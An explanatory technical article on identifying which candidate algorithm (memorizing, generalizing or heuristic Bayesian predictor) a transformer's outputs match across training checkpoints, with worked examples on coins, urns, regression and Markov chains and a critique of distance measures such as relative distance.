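# Tracking which candidate algorithm a model's behavior matches during training

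## Comparing a model in training with candidate algorithms

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose examples and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure changes the weights until the error is small, so no one writes the rule that the finished network follows. One way to identify the rule it has learned is to write down several explicit rules that would also do well on the examples, work out what each would output on some test inputs, and see which of them the network's outputs resemble. Researchers can repeat the comparison on copies of the network saved during training to follow the change from one rule to another. Psychologists have long sorted people's problem-solving strategies in much the same way.

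The comparison is needed because different rules can get the same score. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Half of the million training strings were properly nested, like (()()), and should be accepted. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and should be rejected. A network could therefore get every training string right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the counts were equal. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the same two kinds. The researchers then tested them on strings kept out of training, such as ))((, which have equal counts in the wrong order. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule would; another mostly rejected them, as the nesting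 rule would; and a small third cluster went by the first symbol alone.

Even networks of the same design can learn different algorithms from the same data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 networks of a single design on the same parenthesis data, varying only the random seed and the order of the examples. Most learned to count, and some learned to check the nesting.

### Outputs, loss and checkpoints

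Most of the networks in this research are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of symbols and usually outputs a probability for each symbol that could come next. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) uses an alphabet of ten symbols, so the model outputs ten probabilities that add up to one at each position. In other studies, the transformer outputs a single number. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), the input is a list of data points with their target values, and the output is an estimate of the next target.

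The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. When the model estimates a number, the loss is usually the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. When the model predicts probabilities for the next symbol, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one hundredth gives 4.6. Each training step runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Raventós and colleagues trained their larger model for 500,000 steps, with 256 sequences in each.

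A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, saved checkpoints at both even and logarithmic intervals, so more of them came from early in training. A single checkpoint can be misleading, even outside toy problems. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) studied fine-tuned language models, some with around 30 billion weights, and selected for each the checkpoint that scored best on data like its fine-tuning data. Every model still fell short on at least one test set of another kind. For the OPT family, scores on these other test sets swung widely and mostly unpredictably during training.

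### Tasks and in-context learning

A trained transformer can adapt to a problem without any change to its weights. If the input contains several pairs of numbers that follow one hidden formula, the model can often use the pairs to predict the next value correctly. This is called in-context learning, and the hidden rule behind a sequence is called its task. For Raventós and colleagues, a task is a list of eight coefficients. Each target is the sum of eight input numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise. For Park and colleagues, a task is a Markov chain, a table that gives, for each of the ten symbols, the probability of every symbol that might follow it.

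Before training, the researchers draw a fixed number of tasks from a much wider distribution. Each training sequence uses one of these tasks with freshly generated data, so tasks recur many times during training, though the exact sequences are unlikely to. The number of distinct tasks is called the task diversity. Park and colleagues varied it from 4 to 2,048. Carroll and colleagues varied it from 1 to 32,768 and added a run with unlimited tasks.

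In-distribution tests use new sequences from the training tasks. Out-of-distribution tests use sequences from tasks that were not in the training set. "Out-of-distribution" has a narrower meaning here than it often does in machine learning, because the new tasks come from the same wide distribution as the training tasks and differ only in their coefficients or tables.

A model can do well on the training tasks in two ways. It can store the tasks in its weights and infer which one produced the current sequence, or it can estimate the task from the sequence alone. The first method has lower loss in-distribution but fails on new tasks. Its advantage shrinks as tasks are added because, as Carroll and colleagues note, the two estimates for any given input converge. With very many tasks, the training loss barely distinguishes a model that has memorized them from one that has not.

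### Two predictors of a coin

Bayesian statistics gives both strategies an exact form, as an example with coins shows. Suppose all the training sequences are flips of one of two coins, used equally often. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. The prior, which is the probability of each possible task before any evidence, is then 50% for each coin. Suppose a test sequence opens with two heads. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence under each coin, 0.64 for the first and 0.04 for the second. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling the results to add up to one, gives a posterior of 94% for the first coin and 6% for the second. The posterior prediction averages the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by the posterior, which puts the chance of a third head at about 0.76.

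A statistician who didn't know about the two coins might start from a different prior, on which every bias between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The posterior prediction for heads is then the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. After two flips that both land heads, it is 0.75.

The two predictors differ by about one percentage point, so this test input would barely help show which one a model resembles. Ten heads in a row would distinguish them much better. The two-coin predictor then gives 0.80 for another head, its maximum, because neither training coin lands heads more often than that, while the other predictor gives 11/12, about 0.92. KL divergence measures this gap as the average extra surprise from relying on one forecast when another is correct. It is zero for identical forecasts and about 0.07 in natural-logarithm units when a coin lands heads 80% of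 the time but the forecast is 92%.

The two-coin rule is a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks in the training set. The other is a generalizing predictor, whose prior is the wider distribution the training tasks came from. Bayesian candidates are a good place to begin because, among all possible predictors, the posterior prediction has the lowest expected logarithmic loss. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) set out the standard proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. A model with unlimited capacity, data and training would therefore end up making the posterior prediction. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer on something close to the coin problem, using sequences of zeros and ones in which every frequency of ones was equally likely. They gave it 32 symbols, five of them ones, and had it continue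 the sequence many times. The frequencies of ones in the completed sequences closely followed the exact posterior, whose average is 6/34, or about 0.18.

The proof does not show which predictor a real model will resemble when it is trained on finitely many tasks. The memorizing predictor has the lowest training loss for any finite number of tasks. Yet Raventós and colleagues found that, with enough tasks, their transformers came close to the generalizing predictor instead, with a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor's. Researchers measure which predictor a model matches because relying on theory alone would have led them to the wrong one in this case.

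### The method in four steps

1. Write down the candidate predictors. The candidate set usually contains a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, and often heuristic predictors too, which ignore some of the useful information. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used four candidates for the Markov-chain problem. Two memorize and two generalize, and within each pair one looks only at how often each symbol occurs while the other looks at which symbol follows which.

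2. Choose test inputs and compute what every candidate outputs on them. The inputs have to make the candidates disagree, as ten heads do and two heads do not. Gibson and colleagues drew sequences both from the training chains and from new ones, and gave the two sources equal weight.

3. Run each checkpoint on the same inputs and measure the distance between its outputs and those of each candidate. Squared differences serve for outputs that are single numbers, and KL divergence for probabilities.

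4. Plot the distances over training. If the curve for one candidate falls and later rises while the curve for another keeps falling, the model has moved from the first algorithm toward the second.

Carroll and colleagues' regression experiments show what the last two steps add to an ordinary loss curve. At intermediate task diversity, their transformers' loss on new tasks fell and then rose. The curve alone shows only that the models lost an ability they once had. The researchers also measured the distances to both predictors and found that the models first approached the generalizing predictor and then moved toward the memorizing one.

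All four steps require only sending inputs to the saved checkpoints and recording the outputs, so they can be done without access to the weights. But the answer depends on the candidate set. Some candidate will always be nearest, even if the model is doing something not in the set, so the size of the smallest distance matters as well as which candidate is nearest.

### Why the tasks are small and artificial

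Nobody can write down the exact posterior prediction for the next word of a newspaper article, because the set of possible tasks and the prior over them are unknown. Agarwal and colleagues give this as their reason for building "Bayesian wind tunnels", small problems in which the right probabilities are known at every position. In one of them, each sequence hides a random one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols with 20 others and reveals it pair by pair. After five pairs, the exact prediction for a new symbol is 1/15 for each unused partner and zero for the rest. There are about 2.4 billion billion such pairings and only 100,000 training sequences, so a model cannot succeed by memorizing them. Because the exact predictions are known, Agarwal and colleagues could measure the KL divergence between them and their transformer's predictions, which was below 0.001. Similarly, *Universal priors* (2026)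 compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator only in cases where the estimator is easy to compute.

Artificial tasks also give the experimenter control. Raventós and colleagues could change the number of tasks and keep everything else fixed, which is hardly possible with text from the internet. The models can also be tiny, like the two-layer transformer Park and colleagues used, so a study can include dozens of full training runs. The drawback is that these setups are far removed from the systems people use. A language model trained on ordinary text has no short, agreed list of algorithms it might be following, and results from coins and Markov chains are only hypotheses about how it behaves.

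### What, when and how

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, sort earlier research on in-context learning into work on what strategy a model's behavior follows, when the model follows it (at which point in training and with what training data), and how the network carries it out internally. Researchers can answer the first question by finding the candidate predictor closest to the model's behavior, and the second by repeating the measurement across checkpoints and training sets. These comparisons don't directly show how the network carries out the strategy.

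To learn how a model computes its predictions, researchers have to examine its internals. Gibson and colleagues did this on the same models whose outputs they had compared with the candidate algorithms. After sorting the checkpoints by their outputs, they examined attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions in its input. Where the outputs matched the generalizing predictor that uses pairs of symbols, the second layer concentrated on whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Where they matched the memorizing predictor that uses pairs, the same layer spread its attention across the sequence. The researchers then disabled the connections between the network's parts one at a time to see which ones the predictions depended on. The internal evidence divided the checkpoints into the same groups as the output comparison. That agreement need not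 hold for other networks. Among the parenthesis classifiers, Li and colleagues found models that all followed the nesting rule but used different internal mechanisms.

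## Memorizing, generalizing and heuristic predictors

The recipe behind the two coin predictors gives all the Bayesian candidates: average the tasks' predictions for the next item, using the posterior as the weights. Wurgaft and colleagues define both predictors this way, with w standing for a task:

Memorizing: M(next) = Σ p(w | sequence) × p(next | w, sequence), summed over the training tasks

Generalizing: G(next) = ∫ p(w | sequence) × p(next | w, sequence) dw, over every task in the wider distribution

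The memorizing and generalizing predictors differ only in their priors. The generalizing predictor's prior is continuous, while the memorizing predictor's is discrete, with a probability of 1/D for each of the D training tasks and zero for every other task. Multiplying zero by a likelihood still gives zero, so the memorizing predictor assigns no probability to a task outside the training set, however long the sequence.

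### Urns

In Wurgaft and colleagues' simplest setting, each task is an urn of balls in 8, 12 or 16 colors, mixed in fixed proportions, and a sequence is a series of random draws from the urn with replacement. The order of the draws carries no information, so both predictors need only the count of each color.

As a two-color example, suppose the training data came equally often from two urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 30% red. The test sequence is red, red, blue. Its likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the 80% urn and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 under the 30% urn. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior is 0.128/(0.128 + 0.063) = 0.670 for the 80% urn and 0.330 for the other. The memorizing predictor therefore gives red a probability of 0.670 × 0.8 + 0.330 × 0.3 = 0.635 for the next ball.

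The generalizing predictor starts from a uniform prior, on which every proportion of red, p, is equally likely. After r reds and b blues, its prediction is the average of p under the posterior:

∫ pʳ⁺¹(1−p)ᵇ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1−p)ᵇ dp, with both integrals from 0 to 1

The lower integral equals r! b!/(r+b+1)!, and the upper one is the same with r+1 in place of r. Almost everything cancels, leaving (r+1)/(r+b+2), the same rule as for the coins. After red, red, blue this is 3/5, or 0.600. With m colors, the probability of a color is its count plus one, divided by the number of draws plus m. Statisticians call the added one a pseudo-count. (The appendix by Wurgaft and colleagues prints the denominator as the sequence length alone, but the probabilities would then add up to more than one.)

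A model that output 0.62 here would be about equally near both candidates. Four blues in a row are a much better test. Their likelihood is 0.0016 under the 80% urn and 0.2401 under the 30% urn, so the memorizing predictor puts almost all its weight on the 30% urn and gives red a probability of 0.303. More blues can't push that below 0.3, but the generalizing predictor is already at 1/6 (0.167) and would keep falling. The KL divergence between the two forecasts is about 0.003 after red, red, blue and 0.057 after four blues, roughly twenty times as large.

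### Linear regression

In a regression task with coefficients w, each target is w·x plus noise with variance σ². The model outputs one number and is trained to minimize squared error, so its best output is the average of the possible targets given everything in the sequence. The noise has mean zero, so the best prediction is the posterior mean of the coefficients applied to the new input, as Raventós and colleagues show.

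Let S(w) be the sum of the squared errors that coefficients w would make on the examples so far. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood of those examples is proportional to exp(−S(w)/2σ²). A discrete prior over the training tasks w₁, w₂ and so on gives the memorizing predictor's estimate of the coefficients:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−S(wᵢ)/2σ²) ÷ Σ exp(−S(wᵢ)/2σ²)

The discrete minimum mean-squared-error estimator (dMMSE) is a weighted average of the training tasks, in which the tasks that fit the examples best get the most weight. Without noise, it reduces to choosing the single training task with the smallest squared error (*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, 2025). Before the first example, the estimator is the plain average of all the training tasks.

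For the generalizing predictor, the prior is the distribution that produced the training tasks, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each coefficient. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−S(w)/2σ² − |w|²/2), where |w|² is the sum of the squared coefficients. This is another Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak, and the peak lies where S(w) + σ²|w|² is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

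ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their targets and I is the identity matrix. The formula is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty equals σ² only because the prior variance is 1. In general it is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, more noise pulls the estimate harder toward zero, and a wider prior lets the data count for more.

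dMMSE and ridge can give very different estimates even with one coefficient. Suppose the two training tasks have coefficients 1 and −1, σ² is 0.25, and the sequence contains one example with input 1 and target 0.5. The squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25, so dMMSE gives the tasks weights of 0.982 and 0.018 and estimates the coefficient as 0.96. Ridge estimates it as 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. If the same example appears sixteen times, the dMMSE estimate moves to 1.00 and the ridge estimate to 0.49. For a new task whose true coefficient is 0.5, the extra examples therefore concentrate dMMSE's weight further on a wrong coefficient.

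Ridge regression is the generalizing predictor only for Gaussian tasks. Raventós and colleagues also drew coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. In place of a formula for the optimal predictor, they used a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of Laplace tasks, and compared the other models' error on new tasks with this transformer's.

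### Markov chains

The order of symbols matters in a Markov chain, so the four candidates that Gibson and colleagues used differ in their evidence as well as their prior. The candidates are 1-Mem, 2-Mem, 1-Gen and 2-Gen, where 1 means the predictor uses single symbols and 2 means it uses pairs.

Write b for the current symbol, a for a possible next symbol and C for the number of symbols in the alphabet. Both memorizing predictors average the stored tables' probabilities of moving from b to a:

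Σ Lₖ × Tₖ(b→a) ÷ Σ Lₖ, summed over the training chains

They differ in the likelihood Lₖ. For 2-Mem, it is the probability of the first symbol multiplied by the chain's probability for every transition in the sequence. For 1-Mem, it is the product of the long-run frequencies with which the chain visits each symbol that occurred. The generalizing predictors are smoothed counts:

1-Gen = (times a has occurred + 1) ÷ (length of the sequence + C)

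2-Gen = (times a has followed b + 1) ÷ (times any symbol has followed b + C)

Take an alphabet of two symbols, A and B, and two training chains. One switches to the other symbol 90% of the time, and one repeats the current symbol 90% of the time. After the sequence A B A B A B A, the four predictors give these probabilities that B comes next:

| Predictor | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
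| 1-Mem | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | nearly all the weight on the switching chain | 0.90 |
| 1-Gen | (3 + 1)/(7 + 2) | 0.44 |
| 2-Gen | (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) | 0.80 |

Both chains visit A and B equally often in the long run, so 1-Mem, which uses only symbol frequencies, gives each chain half the weight. Pairs of consecutive symbols quickly distinguish the chains, since six switches in a row are about 531,000 times as likely under the switching chain as under the other.

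Park and colleagues, who first proposed these four candidates, call the memorizing pair "retrieval" and the generalizing pair "inference". Their formulas match those above except for 1-Gen, where they use the raw frequency without adding one. This matters in short sequences because a raw frequency gives a symbol that has not yet appeared a probability of zero, and the logarithmic loss is infinite if that symbol comes next.

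The four predictors are Bayesian in different senses. In this setup every possible row of a transition table is equally likely, so 2-Gen is the exact posterior prediction for a new chain, and 2-Mem is exact for the training chains. The single-symbol versions wrongly treat successive symbols as independent draws. 1-Gen also uses an approximate prior, because Gibson and colleagues had no exact formula for the long-run frequencies that random tables produce. A researcher specifying a Bayesian candidate therefore has to state both the likelihood and the prior.

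Wurgaft and colleagues also apply the recipe to a classification task, where the two predictors look less alike. Each sequence lists noisy items with labels of 0 or 1 and ends with a noisy copy of one of those items, whose label the model must predict. The memorizing predictor averages the labels of all items in the training set, giving the most weight to those closest to the final item. It does not use the rest of the sequence. The generalizing predictor takes the same kind of average over the items in the sequence. Its prior covers only those items because the final item is always a copy of one of them.

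### Heuristic predictors

Whether a rule is a heuristic depends on the task. Counting single symbols is the optimal way to predict draws from a new urn, because the order of the draws carries no information. For a Markov chain, the same rule is a heuristic because it ignores the transitions between symbols, which are the most useful evidence in the sequence.

An even simpler heuristic ignores the sequence and always predicts the average over the wide distribution. For urns with eight colors, it gives every color a probability of 1/8. In regression, it outputs zero, since positive and negative targets are equally likely. A network might begin training this way, before it has learned to use its input. Wurgaft and colleagues considered this constant prediction as a third candidate, but it described their models poorly after the very start of training. They left it out of their main analysis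 but kept it as a baseline for poor performance.

Heuristics can also be Bayesian predictors with the wrong assumptions. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) generated sequences from a 16-symbol alphabet in which each symbol encoded a hidden pair of values, one with two options and one with eight. Each value followed its own Markov chain, and the code mapping pairs to symbols changed from sequence to sequence. The optimal predictor averages over all possible codes, while the heuristic treats the symbols as one ordinary Markov chain, as 2-Gen would. After 1,024 symbols, the optimal predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true transition tables, and the heuristic's was 0.124 bits higher.

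Two transformers with two layers had losses of 0.134 and 0.143 bits, and two with eight layers and more training had losses of 0.040. Comparing the smaller models with the heuristic suggests a specific hypothesis, that they learned the transitions but missed the hidden pairs. Without that comparison, they would just look like poor approximations of the optimum. The evidence for the hypothesis is thin, because quite different predictions can produce similar losses.

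### Bayes-optimal for which prior?

Another experiment by Feder and Urbanke shows why a claim that a model is "Bayes-optimal" should specify the prior. They trained one transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins of every possible bias. Each closely matched the Bayesian predictor for its own training data. On the same 256-flip sequences from 20% and 80% coins, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit gap between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors. The second model was reliably worse on these sequences even though it was close to Bayes-optimal for the prior it was trained on.

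Even with the prior stated, a predictor is optimal only on average over tasks drawn from that prior. After four blues, the memorizing predictor's 0.303 is almost exactly right if the balls came from the 30% urn, but the generalizing predictor's 0.167 is much closer if they came from a new urn with 10% red.

The same ambiguity lies behind a dispute over the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on a finite set of tasks came close to ridge regression, and called this behavior non-Bayesian. They were testing a theory, proposed by Xie and colleagues in 2021, that a model learns a prior over its training tasks and then infers which one fits the current sequence. If that were the full explanation, the models should have matched dMMSE, but those trained on many tasks did much better than dMMSE on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues agree that ridge regression is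 the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior, but they call the model "non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution".

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the theory could still hold if the models had a prior over the training tasks but stored the tasks imprecisely. They compared the transformer with a smoothed version of dMMSE, whose prior replaces each training task with a small Gaussian cloud around it. With no smoothing this predictor is dMMSE, and with too much its prior is far wider than the true one, so they chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With 8,192 or more training tasks, the transformer still did better than the smoothed predictor, so imprecise storage of this kind does not explain its success.

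Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They argue that the generalizing predictor is Bayes-optimal for the wider distribution, and that a learner can also have a prior over predictors. If that prior favors simpler predictors, choosing the generalizing one can be the Bayesian choice overall, even though the memorizing one fits the training data better. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a bias toward simplicity and a network that learns less from each example than an ideal learner would.

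The two groups accept the same formulas but disagree about which prior counts. Raventós and colleagues use the distribution of tasks in the training data, while Wurgaft and colleagues include preferences that the network has before training. The narrower claim by Raventós and colleagues still holds, because the models did depart from the best predictor for the tasks they trained on. The reply by Wurgaft and colleagues would be empty if a prior could be found to make any behavior count as Bayesian. They avoid this problem by fixing the form of their prior, fitting three numbers and predicting training conditions they had left out of the fit. They also report a departure that their assumptions don't cover, in which some models trained with a constant learning rate stopped partway toward the memorizing predictor instead of reaching it as they had predicted.

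Other researchers use the word more loosely. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) assumes that transformers learn the Bayes-optimal predictor and cites Raventós and colleagues among its evidence. The assumption fits their models trained on few tasks, which matched dMMSE. It fits their models trained on many tasks only if the prior is taken to be the Gaussian rather than the list of training tasks.

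### When the candidates converge

The two regression estimates converge as the number of tasks grows because dMMSE is a ratio of two sums over tasks drawn at random from the Gaussian. By the law of large numbers, each sum divided by the number of tasks approaches an integral over the whole Gaussian, and the ratio of those integrals is the ridge estimate. Carroll and colleagues state that this convergence has probability one for any fixed sequence of examples, though with finitely many tasks, memorizing them always gives some advantage.

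The urns show how fast this can happen. If there are ten known urns instead of two, holding 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% red, then after four blues the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.170 and the generalizing predictor gives it 0.167, so this sequence no longer separates the candidates well. A longer sequence still does. After a hundred blues, the memorizing predictor gives 0.050, since no known urn has less red than that, and the generalizing predictor gives 0.010. But only about one training sequence in 1,700 would start with a hundred blues, so training would have done little to shape the model's output there.

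The number of training tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Ten urns cover the range from 0 to 100% quite well, but covering a space of eight coefficients takes far more tasks. With about a million training tasks, Raventós and colleagues found that the gap between dMMSE and ridge on new tasks widened considerably as they went from 8 coefficients to 32. With 8 coefficients and 32,768 tasks, their transformer already did as well as ridge on new tasks, while dMMSE still did clearly worse. The two candidates were therefore still distinct, and the transformer had departed from dMMSE.

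How much the candidates differ also depends on the length of the sequence. On a training task, dMMSE and ridge both approach the true coefficients as examples accumulate. Carroll and colleagues point out that they differ most early on, especially when there are fewer examples than coefficients. A few examples may be enough to recognize a known task but too few to estimate eight unknown coefficients. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues compared the predictors' losses on sequences from 128 training chains. The loss of 2-Mem leveled off after about 100 symbols, while 2-Gen needed about 10,000 to reach a comparable loss. On new tasks, a longer sequence can instead increase the difference between the candidates, as it did with the coefficient of 0.5.

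When two candidates give nearly the same outputs on some inputs, a model can be close to both, and its outputs on those inputs don't determine which one it follows. This happened to Gibson and colleagues with 1-Gen and 1-Mem. When there were many training chains, both predictors gave every symbol close to the same probability, and models early in training resembled both. A score that divides by the gap between the candidates, as relative distance does, also becomes unreliable when that gap is small, because minor errors in the model's outputs can then change the score a lot.

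## Measuring how closely a model matches a candidate

A model can match a candidate predictor by having the same average loss on a set of test inputs, or by giving a similar output on each input. Comparing losses requires no extra measurements, since researchers record them anyway. Equal outputs guarantee equal losses, but two predictors with equal losses can be wrong in different directions. For example, a model that forecasts 60% heads for a fair coin has the same expected logarithmic loss, 0.71, as a candidate that forecasts 40%, although their outputs differ by 20 percentage points.

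### Equal loss and equal outputs

Pathak, Sen and colleagues made both comparisons in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023). Their regression tasks had 20 coefficients, and all the training sequences came from a fixed list of 5 tasks in one experiment and 20 in another. The transformers' errors were about as low as those of two procedures that used the true list. One was the posterior mean, which is the memorizing predictor. The other, argmin, picks the single task on the list that best fits the examples.

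The error curves therefore did not show which procedure the transformers resembled, so Pathak and colleagues averaged the squared difference between the transformer's prediction and each candidate's. The six candidates were the posterior mean and argmin, each with the true list of tasks or with a list that one of two algorithms estimated from data. The posterior mean with the true list was the closest in every setting.

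Equal loss does imply equal outputs when the candidate is optimal for the test data. Write f for the model's output, y for the target and g for the output of a candidate that always gives the average of y for the sequence it receives. Then

(f − y)² = (g − y)² + (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(g − y)

For any given sequence, f and g are fixed and g − y averages to zero, so the last term also averages to zero. The model's loss therefore exceeds the candidate's by exactly the mean squared difference between their outputs. The same argument works for probabilities, where the extra log loss equals the average KL divergence of the model's forecast from the candidate's.

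This covers the memorizing predictor on training tasks and the generalizing predictor on new tasks, but not the generalizing predictor on training tasks or a heuristic that ignores useful evidence. A model could have the same training loss as ridge regression and still make quite different predictions, which only a direct comparison of outputs would reveal.

### Averaging the differences

Raventós and colleagues measure the match by a mean squared difference:

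Δ = average of (model's prediction − candidate's prediction)² ÷ D

The average covers all 16 positions in each of many sequences, and D is the number of coefficients, usually 8. Dividing by D makes problems of different sizes comparable, because the typical squared target grows in proportion to D. The researchers compute Δ for dMMSE and for ridge, on training tasks and on new tasks, so each model gets four numbers.

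For probabilities, the KL divergence of a forecast q from a forecast p is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × log[p(a)/q(a)], summed over the possible next symbols a

The divergence depends on which predictor is p. Suppose a candidate gives heads a probability of 50% and a model gives it 1%. The divergence is 1.61 with the candidate as p and 0.64 with the model as p. Gibson and colleagues use the candidate as p, which heavily penalizes a model for nearly ruling out a symbol that the candidate treats as likely. Wurgaft and colleagues average the divergences from the two orders, so swapping the predictors doesn't change the result.

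Gibson and colleagues average the divergence over the positions in each sequence and weight the two sources of sequences equally:

D = ½ × (average KL on training chains) + ½ × (average KL on new chains)

This gives one number per candidate, which makes it easy to compare many checkpoints, but it can hide a real match. In one variation, Gibson and colleagues used sparse chains, in which most transitions are very unlikely. The training loss indicated that the models had reached 2-Mem, the memorizing predictor that uses pairs of symbols, but D did not show the match. The researchers think this is probably because 2-Mem makes extreme predictions on new chains.

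The equation for extra loss supports their explanation. 2-Mem is optimal on the training chains, so a training loss close to 2-Mem's means that the first half of D was small. The mismatch must have come from the new chains, where training did not push the model to reproduce 2-Mem's mistakes. Reporting the two halves separately, as Raventós and colleagues do with their four numbers, would have shown the match on the training chains.

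### Relative distance and its blind spot

To compare two candidates across hundreds of training conditions, it helps to have a single score. Wurgaft and colleagues define one, with h for the model, G for the generalizing predictor, M for the memorizing predictor and d for whatever distance the researcher has chosen:

r = [d(h,G) − d(h,M)] ÷ d(G,M)

relative distance = (r + 1)/2

If the model's outputs equal G's, r is −1 and the relative distance is 0. If they equal M's, r and the relative distance are both 1. A model equally far from G and M has a relative distance of 0.5.

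In the earlier example with two training urns, one 80% red and the other 30% red, M gives red a probability of 0.303 after four blues and G gives it 0.167. If d is the absolute difference between two probabilities, d(G,M) is 0.137. A model that outputs 0.25 is 0.083 from G and 0.053 from M, so r is 0.030/0.137, or 0.22. The relative distance is 0.61, so the model is between the candidates and somewhat closer to the memorizing one.

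A model that outputs 0.50 is 0.333 from G and 0.197 from M. The difference between those distances equals the gap between the two candidates, so r is 1 and the relative distance is 1.0. This score classifies the model as a perfect memorizer, and a model that outputs 0.40 or 0.90 would get the same score. Yet 0.50 is farther from M than M is from G, and neither candidate would output it after four blues.

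With squared differences as d, the same model would score 2.44, and a score above 1 would at least be a sign that something was wrong. Wurgaft and colleagues report that their scores occasionally fell outside the range from 0 to 1, for example early in training, when a regression model might give the same constant answer to every input. They clamp such scores, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. Clamping keeps a heatmap's color scale readable, but it also hides the out-of-range scores that could reveal a problem.

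A score in the middle of the range can also mislead. Suppose there are three colors, and M gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while G gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A model that outputs 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 is halfway between the two and scores 0.5. A model that outputs 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 also scores 0.5 because it is equally far from both, even though it puts most of its probability on a color to which both candidates give only 0.2.

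Relative distance measures where a model is along the line between two candidates, but not how far the model is from that line. A study that uses it therefore has to report the absolute distances as well. Wurgaft and colleagues plot absolute distances in the margins of their heatmaps and in an appendix.

They also check whether the line describes the model well. For each checkpoint, they average the two candidates' predictions, using the relative distance as the weight on M, and measure how far the model is from this average. For the model that outputs 0.50, the clamped score of 1 puts all the weight on M, leaving an error of 0.197. They apply their theory only to checkpoints where this error is low enough.

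The cutoff is 20% of the way from the smallest observed error to the largest for urns and classification, and 10% for regression. Because the cutoff depends on the observed range, some checkpoints would pass even if the average never fitted well. The case for using two candidates therefore also depends on the separate finding that the error quickly fell to a small value.

The score is also unstable when the candidates are close together. After red, red, blue, they differ by only 0.035, so an error of 0.01 in the model's output can move the relative distance by 0.29. After four blues, the same error moves it by 0.07.

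### Close to everything

Absolute distances also need a baseline, because a model can be close to a candidate for uninteresting reasons. For example, Gibson and colleagues found that with many training chains, the model resembled both 1-Gen and 1-Mem. They attribute this to both predictors being close to the uniform prediction, which gives each of the ten symbols a probability of 0.1.

A chain with a random transition table usually visits its ten symbols about equally often, so 1-Gen gives each one a probability fairly near 0.1. With hundreds of stored chains, the same symbol counts fit many of them, so 1-Mem averages many random tables and its probabilities are also close to 0.1.

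A model that had learned only that no symbol is especially common would be close to both candidates. Closeness alone therefore doesn't show that a model counts symbols, let alone whether it has memorized any chains. Adding the uniform prediction as another candidate would help detect this case, since a model that followed 1-Gen should be clearly closer to 1-Gen than to uniform.

Unusual test sequences would help more. If one symbol fills 90 of the 100 places in a sequence, 1-Gen gives that symbol a probability of 0.83, far from the uniform 0.10. But such sequences would be very rare in training, so the model's output on them might be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary ones.

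### Choosing the test inputs

The regression experiments of Pathak and colleagues are an early example of comparing a model with its candidates separately at each context length (the number of examples in the input), in this case from 1 to 60. When two candidates differ only on short inputs, an average over all lengths mostly measures how closely the model matches them on longer inputs, where they agree.

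The posterior mean averages over the training tasks, while argmin picks the task that fits best. An input with one ambiguous example can show which of the two a model matches, but an input with many examples can't, because both procedures then give nearly the same estimate. Suppose the training tasks have a single coefficient, 1 or −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the sequence has one example with input 1 and target 0.1. Argmin chooses the task with coefficient 1, which fits slightly better. The posterior mean gives that task a weight of only 0.69 and estimates the coefficient as 0.38. If the same example appears sixteen times, both procedures give 1.00.

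Researchers can also design tasks that separate memorizing from generalizing. Raventós and colleagues tested models on tasks between pairs of training tasks, moving gradually from one task's list of coefficients to the other's. They rescaled each intermediate list so that its Euclidean length was the average of the pair's. Otherwise, the midpoint between two nearly opposite tasks would have had coefficients close to zero.

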